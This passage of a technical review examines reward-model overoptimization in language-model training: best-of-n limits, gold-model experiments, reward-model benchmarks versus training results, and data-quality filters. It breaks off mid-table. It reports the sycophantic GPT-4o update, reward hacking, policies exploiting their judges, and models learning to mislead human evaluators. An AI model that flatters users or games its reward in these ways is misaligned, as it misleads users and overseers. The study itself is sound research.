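$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

*K* limits how much quality can improve, even for someone who knows the quality of every answer. Moving a policy by *K* nats can raise quality about as much as picking the best of $e^K$ answers. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of that many answers is about $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations above average.

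The limit from *M* applies however far the policy is allowed to move. *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* answers. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the best guess about its quality is the average. About 2*pM* of the compared answers are relevant to a given prompt, and the best of those is at most about $\sqrt{2\ln(2pM)}$ standard deviations above average.

These limits rise very slowly as data is added. If every answer were relevant to every prompt, using 500 times as many comparisons (300,000 instead of 600) would raise the second limit on gain by 37 percent, from 3.8 standard deviations to 5.2.

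In practice, the KL budget should grow with log *M*. Each doubling of the comparisons justifies about 0.7 more nats, which for best-of-*n* means doubling *n*. The proof leaves some uncertainty about this rate, because the method Aouad and colleagues use to show that such gains are achievable compares every pair within a set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, and with that method the useful *n* grows only with the square root of *M*. The rule also doesn't give a starting value, since nobody knows *p*. A developer who has found by testing that quality peaks at *n* = 100 with 10,000 comparisons might look for the new peak between 300 and 1,000 after collecting 100,000.

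To test the law, Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment on a larger scale. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the reward models trained on its labels had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The data came from 1,000 prompts with 300 comparisons each. For each amount of data, they found the highest average gold score that best-of-*n* reached on 128 new prompts, with *n* up to 8,192.

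For the smallest reward model, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0 percent for log *M*, 80 percent for the square root of *M* and 57 percent for *M* itself. For the two larger models, the square root of log *M* had a small but statistically significant advantage over log *M*. When the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the fits explained between 94.7 and 96.3 percent of the variation, and log *M* fit slightly better for the smallest model. The evidence is therefore strong that returns to data diminish about as fast as a logarithm, but much weaker that the formula needs the square root.

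Two features of the design limit what the fit can support. The researchers varied the amount of data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered just two prompts. Some of the apparent effect of more comparisons may therefore come from more varied comparisons. The researchers also reweighted a fixed pool of answers instead of training policies with reinforcement learning. Reweighting cannot produce the new kinds of answer that make training riskier than selection.

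The theory also covers only the height of the peak, not the fall after it. If a reward model were the best possible estimate of quality given its data, raising the budget would never lower the expected gain, and the curve would level off. Some curves fall because their reward models make less than the best possible use of their data.

### Curves that do not fall

Optimizing against an imperfect reward model doesn't always lower true quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that a constant error does no harm to best-of-*n*. The error can also vary between prompts, because best-of-*n* only compares answers to the same prompt. For example, a reward model could overrate every answer to medical questions by five points without affecting selection. Selection is affected by how errors differ between answers to one prompt, and an average error across prompts may reveal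 little about those differences.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) write that as *n* grows, true quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They say the shape depends on whether quality rises or falls as the score increases, both among the lowest-scoring responses and among the highest-scoring ones.

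They also state a theorem that the curve can turn at most once, which is too strong. Suppose every answer is either good or bad, and the good ones are those the reward model ranks between the 90th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.01 percent. A random answer is good 9 percent of the time. Best-of-30 returns a good answer 70 percent of the time, best-of-1,000 only about 10 percent, and best-of-100,000 nearly always. A real reward model is unlikely to look like this, but the example shows that seeing a peak does not guarantee that developers know the rest of the curve.

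### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning its answers pleased people at the expense of honesty. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version.

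OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

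OpenAI's offline tests of the update, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version while the rest kept the old one, and those who got the new version seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges its A/B tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A flattering model can do well on all of these for the same reason it did well on the new reward signal, so the A/B test had the same error it needed to detect.

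The one check with different weaknesses was a group of expert testers who talked to the model. Some of them reported that it felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. According to The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting, the team responsible for the model's tone warned that the version was too sycophantic, but the company preferred it because users in the A/B test came back more often. If that is right, OpenAI's audit caught the problem, but the company gave the audit too little weight.

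The episode is weaker evidence about the curve. OpenAI changed several things at once, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, and it called its explanation an early assessment. It has not published measurements of how quality changed as the weight on user feedback increased, so outsiders cannot tell whether a smaller weight would have improved quality or any weight would have reduced it.

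### From gold reward models to people

The rise and fall also appears when people rather than a model judge the outputs. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen it in 2020 with paid labellers. They trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, optimizing some lightly and others heavily against the same reward model, and asked the labellers to compare the results with summaries written by people. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, the labellers' preferences fell further below the reward model's predictions, until higher predictions corresponded to worse summaries. *AlpacaFarm* reported a similar rise and fall with crowdworkers who judged answers to general instructions.

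True quality can also rise and then fall when answers are simply right or wrong. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applied best-of-*n* to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. As *n* grew, the share of correct answers rose and then fell with several reward models. Gui and colleagues rarely saw such declines in their own data, so the declines depend a good deal on the reward model and the task.

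The gold-model experiments may be too optimistic about where true quality peaks. *AlpacaFarm* trained reward models on labels from three sources: crowdworkers, a pool of 13 simulated annotators with random noise added, and a single GPT-4 prompt. The same kind of annotator then judged the results, though the simulated pool did so without the added noise. Overoptimization appeared with the crowdworkers and the pool but not with the single prompt. GPT-4 was no less accurate than a person, since it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 68 percent of the time, slightly more often than another human did. But it was more consistent, as its individual judgements differed from its own majority judgement about 10 percent of the time, compared with about 35 percent for people.

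A developer who relied on the GPT-4 labels would have concluded that more optimization was safe, and would also have picked the wrong method. Best-of-1,024 did much better than reinforcement learning with GPT-4 as the judge, but people preferred the answers from reinforcement learning. The labels in Gao and colleagues' experiment were perfectly consistent, because the answer with the higher gold score was always labelled as better. With the same number of human-labelled comparisons, the peak in true quality is probably lower and comes earlier.

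Similarity between the gold model and the smaller ones could bias the results in the same direction. In the 2022 experiment, all the models came from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, and Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models might make the set-up unrepresentative. If a small model and the gold model make the same mistake, the experiment counts it as quality. Researchers usually make the gold model much larger because real preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains. But the largest reward model in 2022 was half the size of the gold one. Aouad and colleagues' design is better in this respect because its gold model is based on Meta's Llama and its smaller ones on Alibaba's Qwen.

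A gold model can also be wrong. When the researchers increased the number of answers to the riddle to 30,000, the small reward model gave its highest score to a sentence about a pothole. The gold model scored that sentence 0.55, compared with 0.48 for the sponge, so the optimization counted as a success in the experiment even though the correct answer is a sponge. These experiments measure the gap between a small reward model and a large one, but not the additional gap between the large one and what people want, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work.

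Using people as the gold standard narrows that distance but doesn't close it, because their approval is also a measure. GPT-4o's users liked the sycophantic version when they tried it. Approval can also fail to rise when quality improves. In an additional experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* rewarded models directly for correct answers. The models became correct more often, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the reward did not improve the models' explanations, and the unconvinced evaluators often marked themselves as unsure.

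## Choosing a reward model: accuracy on fixed examples and results in training

Developers training a chatbot usually compare reward models by their accuracy on a fixed set of labelled answers, because a full training run with each would be too expensive. This accuracy predicts fairly well which reward model will pick best among answers a chatbot has already written, but it is much less reliable for predicting which will produce the best chatbot when used in training.

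### How accuracy is computed

In the simplest test, each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. The reward model scores both answers, and the item counts as correct if the better one scores higher. Random guessing gets about 50 percent of items right. Some reward models are *judges*, language models that read both answers and name the better one. Testers shuffle the order in which judges see the answers, because many judges favour a particular position.

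*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a public test with 1,865 prompts. Most of its items have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25 percent of them right. A reward model that is right on 90 percent of pairs would get about 73 percent of these items right if its mistakes were independent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Scores from tests with different formats are therefore not comparable.

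People or other models wrote the labelled answers before training began. During training, the reward model scores only the policy's own answers, which change as the policy changes. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed how different these two sets of answers can be. They trained five reward models for the same policy and varied how many of the training pairs the policy itself had written. A gold reward model labelled the pairs.

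| Training pairs | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on a standard dataset |
|---|---|---|
| All from the policy | 66% | 63% |
| All from the dataset | 59% | 76% |

A developer who tested on the dataset would choose the reward model that is less accurate on the answers it will score. In these experiments, reward models that were accurate on the dataset but not on the policy's answers gave poor results and tended to cause reward hacking.

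### Judges that reason before they answer

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026), compared accuracy with training results for judges of short stories. They trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story had more votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79 percent of new pairs. They then used its verdicts on other human-written stories to train smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. At every size, the judges that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed set of 1,000 pairs.

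The researchers then trained policies against these judges. Each policy wrote two stories for each prompt, its judge picked one, and training made stories like the chosen one more probable. The gold judge compared stories from successive versions of each policy, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of comparisons.

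In seven of eight matched settings, the answer-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating.

| Policy size (billions) | Judge size (billions) | Lead of the answer-only judge at the peak (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 | 4 | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 | 4 | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 | 8 | 41 | −67 to 143 |
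| 4 | 14 | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 | 4 | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67 percent of comparisons. Five of the intervals exclude zero, but the intervals cover only uncertainty in the comparisons. Each setting had one training run per judge, so they do not show how much the results would change if training were repeated.

A separate comparison, with its own Elo ratings, used judges and policies of 4 billion parameters. The policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 Elo, and the one trained with the answer-only judge peaked at 961. By the end of the run, the policy trained with the reasoning judge had fallen to 501, while that judge's scores for it had kept rising. This is the same pattern of overoptimization as with other reward models.

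Training the same judge further could also raise its accuracy but lead to a worse policy. A version of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge with 79.2 percent accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3 percent accuracy.

Large differences in accuracy still corresponded to differences in training results. Before any training as a judge, the reasoning model of that size was 60 percent accurate, and the policy trained with it peaked at only 542. Among the answer-only judges, increasing the judge's size still helped even when the judge was already bigger than the policy.

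The results do not show that reasoning makes a judge worse to train against. The answer-only judges learned by copying the gold judge's verdicts, while the reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. Either the reasoning or the training method could explain the outcome. The gold judge is also an answer-only model from the same Qwen3 family, so it may favor the same kinds of answers as the answer-only judges.

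There are signs that it does. In the setting where judge and policy both had 4 billion parameters, 94 percent of the stories from the best answer-only policy began with the same line. Readers would soon tire of this, but the gold judge compares only two stories at a time, so repetition across prompts cannot lower a rating. The researchers also had a second, larger judge compare the best policies from two of the settings, and it preferred the answer-only policy in 42 of 80 comparisons. They call this inconclusive, and it does leave open which policies are better. But the answer-only policies' leads of 135 and 269 points under the gold judge imply about 60 wins, so the result is fairly good evidence that much of their advantage depends on the judge.

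### Similar scores, opposite outcomes

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two judges that a benchmark could hardly separate.

| Benchmark | Accuracy of RRM-32B | Accuracy of Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, split into pairs | 88.5% | 87.9% |
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.1% | 65.2% |

The researchers used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy and regularly tested it on mathematics, science, programming, instruction-following and general conversation. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average test score kept improving with Qwen3-14B but collapsed with RRM-32B.

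Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to correct verdicts reached for bad reasons. In their example, someone writes that a presentation went terribly. One answer is kind and uses bullet points, and the other is clinical. A judge that prefers the kind answer because of its bullet points chooses correctly, but training a model against that judge may produce bullet points instead of kindness. On HelpSteer3, 59 percent of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that did not match a reference explanation, compared with 40 percent for Qwen3-14B.

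Across the judges used in training, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the policy's final results, depending on the benchmark. A stricter score, which counts a verdict only if the reasons also match, had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. Much of that difference comes from the one judge that failed. For the six other judges whose results the paper tabulates, the correlations work out at 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. With so few judges, the remaining gap could be due to chance. Accuracy seems to have been a reasonable guide among the judges that worked, but it didn't help identify the one that failed.

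The explanation is plausible but not established. The same language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference explanations and decided whether the judges' reasons matched them. A judge's written reasons may also differ from what determined its verdict.

### Where accuracy predicts well

The best evidence for choosing a reward model by accuracy comes from best-of-*n*. Malik and colleagues had one chatbot write 16 answers to each prompt from seven existing tests of mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and other skills. They then used each of 113 reward models to pick one answer per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 and the average quality of the answers it picked was 0.87.

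This is expected, because best-of-*n* uses only the order of the scores and leaves the policy unchanged. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-*n*. An imperfect one can still select poor responses when *n* is large, and choosing among 16 candidates applies only mild optimization pressure.

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models and PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train the policy Tulu 3 8B SFT. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO. Six of the 17 reward models show the pattern.

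| Model the reward model was built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu only | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu only | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
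| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

(The last two columns average different sets of tests, so they should be read downwards, not across.)

Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest accuracy was also the best at picking answers, but training with it barely improved the policy. Very low accuracy predicted bad training results, but above a score of about 50, higher accuracy made almost no difference among reward models that shared the policy's lineage and were trained on similar prompts. All nine of these produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.7.

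*Lineage* here means the model from which developers trained both the reward model and the policy. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct count as different lineages even though both descend from the same Llama base model. Reward models built from Llama Instruct did worse than their accuracy suggested, and so did those trained only on Skywork data, whose prompts differed from the ones used in PPO. The evidence on lineage comes from three reward models and one policy, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain. The researchers also reported results for the best version of each policy, which hides any later decline.

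Other comparisons also show that accuracy is more useful for selection than for training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that more accurate reward models generally gave better results, but equally accurate ones could give quite different results. The relation between accuracy and results was stronger for best-of-*n* than for PPO.

Making the test resemble the task more closely may help, but the evidence is weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of whether reward models recognize what a particular user wants, and reports that it predicts results on the same kind of task better than two earlier tests do. Across six reward models, its rank correlation with those results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. With only six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

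### Why a perfectly accurate reward model can train slowly

Accuracy depends only on which answer the reward model scores higher, while training also depends on how much higher. The algorithm raises the probability of answers that score above the policy's average and lowers the probability of those that score below it, so if all the answers a policy is likely to write have nearly the same reward, training gets almost no signal.

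Suppose a policy can give four answers to a prompt, each with a probability of 25 percent.

| Answer | True quality | Reward from the accurate model | Reward from the rough model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.03 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 0.02 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The accurate model ranks all six pairs correctly, while the rough model ranks three correctly, no better than guessing. In a simplified form of training, each step multiplies an answer's probability by *e* raised to its reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Average quality starts at 1.5. One step with the rough model raises it to 2.08, because answer A becomes much more likely. One step with the accurate model raises it to 1.51, and reaching 2.08 takes fifty steps.

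Multiplying the accurate model's rewards by 100 would solve the problem here, so developers should put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. This is not always enough, because a reward model may separate fluent answers from gibberish by a wide margin and still give almost equal rewards to the fluent answers that this policy writes.

Razin and colleagues measure the spread as the variance of the reward over the policy's answers to one prompt, which is half the average squared difference between two random answers. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement has a lower limit that grows as the variance shrinks, in proportion to

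$$\left(\text{average variance}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the limit is therefore ten times longer, both for improving the reward and for improving true quality.

To test this, they took their gold reward model and squeezed its scores together without changing their order. On a common scale, its scores then had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the five imperfect models. Training with it raised true quality much more slowly than training with less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, at least one imperfect model worked better than training directly on the gold reward. In longer runs, the gains from the imperfect models levelled off sooner and could reverse, so the reward model that improves quality fastest early in training may not give the best quality at the end.

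A wide spread of rewards has little value if the reward model is inaccurate. In a further experiment with four public reward models, the one with the largest spread produced the largest rise in its own reward but not the largest rise in true quality. The best of the four also differed between policies. A reward model can give clearly different rewards to one policy's answers and nearly the same reward to all of another's, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

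The rough model in the example did well partly because it underrated answer B, which is good but not the best, and so kept the policy from settling on it. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove that such mistakes can speed up training, since a policy that often writes mediocre answers can stay stuck on them for a very long time. They also show that wrong rewards for answers the policy almost never writes have little effect, but their proof requires those answers to be exponentially rarer the longer training lasts, so it offers less assurance as training goes on. A version of accuracy that weights mistakes by the harm they are expected to do usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy, but sometimes still predicted them poorly.

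### What to check before training

The spread of scores is the easiest property to check because it needs no labels. Developers can have the policy write several answers to each of a few hundred training prompts, score them with every candidate reward model on a common scale, and drop any model that hardly distinguishes between the answers. The model with the widest spread isn't necessarily the best, since random errors also widen the spread.

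Measuring accuracy on the same answers requires people or a trusted judge to label pairs of them. Distinguishing accuracies of 66 and 59 percent, as in Razin and colleagues' experiment, takes roughly 750 pairs by the formula used for audits. It usually takes fewer if both reward models score the same pairs. If the candidate is a judge that explains its verdicts, someone should read a sample of the explanations. The labels go out of date as the policy changes, so developers need to repeat the accuracy check on answers from later in training.

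Checking a reward model's lineage only requires reading its documentation. If the most accurate reward model has a different lineage from the policy, Malik and colleagues recommend copying its training recipe instead of using the model itself. A developer would train the policy's starting model with the same data and settings.

These checks don't replace a short trial run with each of the two or three best candidates, in which the resulting policies are compared on an audit measure and not on the candidates' own rewards. A trial can reveal that a reward model barely changes the policy or damages it early, but it can't show that a longer run is safe. When Raychev and colleagues trained policies against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, quality peaked at around step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy and around step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter one. A 100-step trial would have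 ended before either decline began.

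## Data-quality classifiers: what happens as the filter tightens

People can read and check the answers a reward model scores, but the only sure way to find out whether a quality classifier has selected better training data is to train a model on that data. Researchers therefore filter the same crawl at several cut-offs, train a model of the same size on each result, and compare the models.

Choosing data also differs from choosing answers because the value of a page depends on the other pages in the collection. A model trained on ten thousand clear explanations of photosynthesis gains little from another. A filter can therefore keep only good pages and still produce a poor training set.

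### What an ideal classifier rewards

A quality classifier learns to tell a small trusted set from ordinary web text. Nait Saada and colleagues point out that an ideal one does not rank pages simply by how typical they are of the trusted set. Its score depends only on the ratio

$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{web}}(x)}, \qquad s(x) = \frac{r(x)}{1 + r(x)}$$

that is, on how much more common a document is in the trusted set than on the web. Some invented numbers show how much the web's share matters.

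| Kind of page | Share of trusted set | Share of web | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step answers | 10% | 0.2% | 50 | 0.98 |
| Encyclopedic explanations | 40% | 4% | 10 | 0.91 |
| News reports | 45% | 30% | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Adverts, menus and spam | 5% | 65.8% | 0.08 | 0.07 |

News is the largest part of the trusted set, but it scores well below the first two kinds because it is so common on the web. A filter that keeps the top 4.2 percent of the web removes all the news. Among the pages it keeps, explanations outnumber step-by-step answers twenty to one, the same ratio as on the web, compared with four to one in the trusted set.

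As this filter tightens, the kept pages first become more like the trusted set and then less like it. The unfiltered web's mix of pages overlaps with the trusted set's by 39 percent. The overlap rises to 57 percent when the filter removes only adverts and spam, falls to 45 percent when it also removes news, and drops to 10 percent when only step-by-step answers remain. Developers who want to match the trusted set can use *importance sampling*, which draws web pages in proportions that reproduce the trusted set's mix.

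The classifier can also pick up any incidental difference between the two sets. OpenOrca, one of the trusted sets used by Nait Saada and colleagues, consists of instructions with answers written by language models. Its documents are shorter than most web pages, so the classifier learned to treat shortness as quality. Changing the lengths of the trusted documents did not remove this bias, which disappeared only when the researchers also chose ordinary web documents of similar length.

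The choice of ordinary documents matters because it sets the denominator of the ratio. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) replaced random web pages with pages that an earlier classifier had ranked between the 50th and 75th percentiles. These pages were mostly fluent but not very useful, so the new classifier had to learn more than fluency. Its selections produced better models in French and Spanish. The researchers also trained a classifier only on Nordic languages and applied it to French pages. A model trained on its selection did better on average than one trained on a French classifier's selection. This suggests the Nordic classifier had learned something general, but the researchers cannot tell whether it was quality or a shared format, such as Wikipedia markup.

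### Accuracy rises and then falls

Gao ran the first controlled test of filter strictness in 2021. He trained a classifier to separate ordinary web pages from OpenWebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, and used it to filter web pages at six settings. The loosest setting discarded 41 percent of documents and the strictest discarded 93 percent, which correspond to at most 0.5 and 2.7 nats of pressure, respectively. To keep the amount of training text equal, he collected 40 gigabytes at each setting, starting from more raw data when the filter was stricter. He then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each collection and tested it on 13 tasks.

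Average accuracy rose and then fell as the filter tightened. Several tasks showed no clear trend because the models stayed near chance or the results were very noisy. Most of the others showed the same rise and fall, though the best setting varied. On almost every task, the strictest filter did not produce the best model. Gao's error bars cover only the choice of test questions, and he trained one model per setting, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

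Gao attributes the decline to regressional failure, in which selecting for a high score also selects for error. This is probably wrong. Bell-curve noise cannot cause a decline. Heavy-tailed noise that is independent of a page's subject would affect every subject equally, but in Gao's second experiment the decline was much larger in some subjects than in others.

In that experiment he measured how much of each filtered collection resembled books, using another classifier that separated a set of books from OpenWebText. The share of book-like text stayed roughly level until the filter was discarding about 60 percent of the web, then dropped sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts began to disappear even earlier. If the filter had been selecting good writing in general, the share of book-like text should have grown as the filter tightened, because junk pages look nothing like books. The filter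 was removing fiction and medicine because Reddit users rarely linked to them.

Accuracy on the corresponding tasks declined later. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of passages from novels, it fell only after the filter had discarded roughly another 20 percent of the web. Accuracy on a question set based on medical abstracts also declined after the medical text did. The delay slightly weakens the match, and Gao suggests that the tasks differ from the text he used to track them. But the excluded subjects explain the decline much better than noise does, and Gao discusses them at length despite the label he chose. In Messick's terms, the score left out part of what it was meant to measure.

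More recent work supports this explanation. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data to produce models without medical knowledge. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams but showed no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. The loss of medical ability grew with scale. When the filter removed whole documents, the largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. More training compute therefore does not make up for a subject that the filter has removed, and an average over many tasks can easily hide the loss.

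### Better benchmark scores, worse prediction of the trusted text

Nait Saada and colleagues tightened the filter with each of five trusted sets and trained 350-million-parameter models on the text it kept. They always had enough text to train without repeating any. They measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science questions, and how well it predicted the text of the trusted set.

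Accuracy generally improved as the filter tightened with four of the five trusted sets. With the fifth, a collection of mathematical web pages, accuracy fell once the filter became very strict, probably because the pages it kept were too specialized.

As the filter tightened, models got better at predicting the trusted text and then got worse, except when the trusted set was ARC-Easy itself. With two of the sets, OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, a strict filter produced a model that predicted the trusted text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered web. At these settings, the filters did not find more text like the trusted set, which is what developers usually say they are for.

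To see how both results could hold, the researchers ranked the documents in KnowledgePile by classifier score and divided them into tenths. As the filter tightened, models kept getting better at predicting the top tenth but became much worse at predicting the bottom tenth, so the average over all ten improved and then declined. A strict filter in effect discards part of the trusted set, just as the invented filter discarded the news.

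The top tenth was also the part most similar to ARC-Easy. Extra training on that tenth improved a larger model's ARC-Easy accuracy, but the same amount of training on the full set did not. Importance sampling, which matches the whole trusted set, showed the opposite pattern to filtering. With OpenOrca as the trusted set, it gave better predictions of the trusted text but lower accuracy on the benchmark.

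Nait Saada and colleagues argue that the trusted documents the filter discards are probably the worse ones, since they resemble the web and are likely to share its faults. Another explanation is that benchmark questions are also unlike ordinary web text, so a filter that favours pages unlike the web makes the data more like the benchmarks, whether or not those pages are better. Both explanations predict the same ARC-Easy results.

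The paper's most striking comparison is also inconclusive. The researchers took the top 20 percent of the web as a new, much larger trusted set, then trained a second classifier to find text like it. A model trained on the second classifier's top 1 percent scored 53.8 percent, compared with 50.1 percent for a model trained on the new trusted set. They conclude that filtering can beat training on trusted data, but this trusted set was itself filtered web text, so the experiment comes close to comparing a strict filter with a loose one.

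### A test of whether the score is a ladder of quality

Nait Saada and colleagues also proposed a test of data quality that needs no benchmark, which they call *data-conditioning*. A clean dataset is better conditioned than a dirty one if a model trained on the clean text predicts the *dirty* text better than a model trained on the dirty text does. This could not happen with perfect training, because no other data would prepare a model better for dirty text than an unlimited amount of dirty text. Real training is imperfect, and a model can learn the language so much faster from clean text that it predicts even the dirty text better.

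The researchers first tested this idea on datasets they had damaged themselves by shuffling the words in a growing share of the documents. As predicted, models trained on the less damaged datasets usually did better even on the more damaged ones.

Datasets ranked by a quality classifier showed no such order. The researchers used OpenOrca as the trusted set and sorted web pages into separate bands by score. Models trained on pages with average scores did better than models trained on the bottom 30 percent, even when tested on the bottom 30 percent. They also beat models trained on the top 5 percent when tested on the top 5 percent. The researchers suggest the average pages may be more varied.

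The second comparison is a serious problem for treating the score as a ranking of quality, because training on the top-scoring pages was not even the best preparation for predicting other top-scoring pages. Failing the test on low-scoring pages is less damaging. A shuffled document is a damaged copy of a good one, but a low-scoring web page is usually about a different subject, and training on an excellent chemistry textbook may not help a model predict a page of hotel adverts.

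### Whether the benchmark gains carry over

If filters mainly make training data more like benchmarks, their gains should be smaller on benchmarks that nobody used to design the filter. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) built a filter that explicitly targets ten standard benchmarks, ranking web pages by their similarity to questions from the benchmarks' training portions. They then tested the resulting models on those ten benchmarks and on 39 others. The models had 7 billion parameters and were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens from one of two collections of web text, and the filters kept the top 10 percent.

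| Web collection | Filter | Ten targeted benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-RefinedWeb | None | 63.3 | 44.2 |
| DCLM-RefinedWeb | DCLM classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| DCLM-RefinedWeb | Aimed at the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Nemotron-CC | None | 64.9 | 45.0 |
| Nemotron-CC | DCLM classifier | 65.9 | 50.4 |
| Nemotron-CC | Aimed at the ten | 67.5 | 48.5 |

In the first collection, the targeted filter raised scores by 3.2 points on the benchmarks it targeted but did not raise them on the others. In the second, it raised scores on both groups of benchmarks. Mizrahi and colleagues present this as a case of Goodhart's law, which is fair for the first collection. It is not overoptimization, though, because the models never did worse on the other benchmarks than models trained on unfiltered data.

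The DCLM classifier improved results on both sets of benchmarks, which is evidence that an ordinary quality filter brings gains beyond the specific tests used. That evidence is weakened because the 39 benchmarks come from DCLM's own evaluation suite, and DCLM's developers chose their trusted set by testing candidates on benchmarks.

Filters could also raise scores by letting through copies of the test questions. *Gaperon* compared four classifiers and found that the ones that made training more efficient generally also ranked benchmark questions higher. If such questions have leaked onto the web, a filter that keeps the top 5 percent can make them twenty times more common in the training data. But this seems to explain little of the gain. When Mizrahi and colleagues removed text that overlapped with their benchmarks, average accuracy fell from 62.5 to 62.3, which is within the normal variation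 between training runs. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) searched several training collections for runs of 13 words shared with twelve benchmarks. For nine of the benchmarks, fewer than 0.3 percent of items matched in any sample. The other three overlapped most with FineWeb-Edu, a collection filtered for educational value, but the matches were encyclopedia passages that the questions quote, without the answers.

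### Rewriting pages to pass the filter

All these experiments used pages that nobody had written with the classifier in mind. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) instead had a language model rewrite 100,000 random web pages in the style of Wikipedia articles, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. Three public classifiers then scored both versions of each page for educational value from 0 to 5.

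| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages newly admitted at a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
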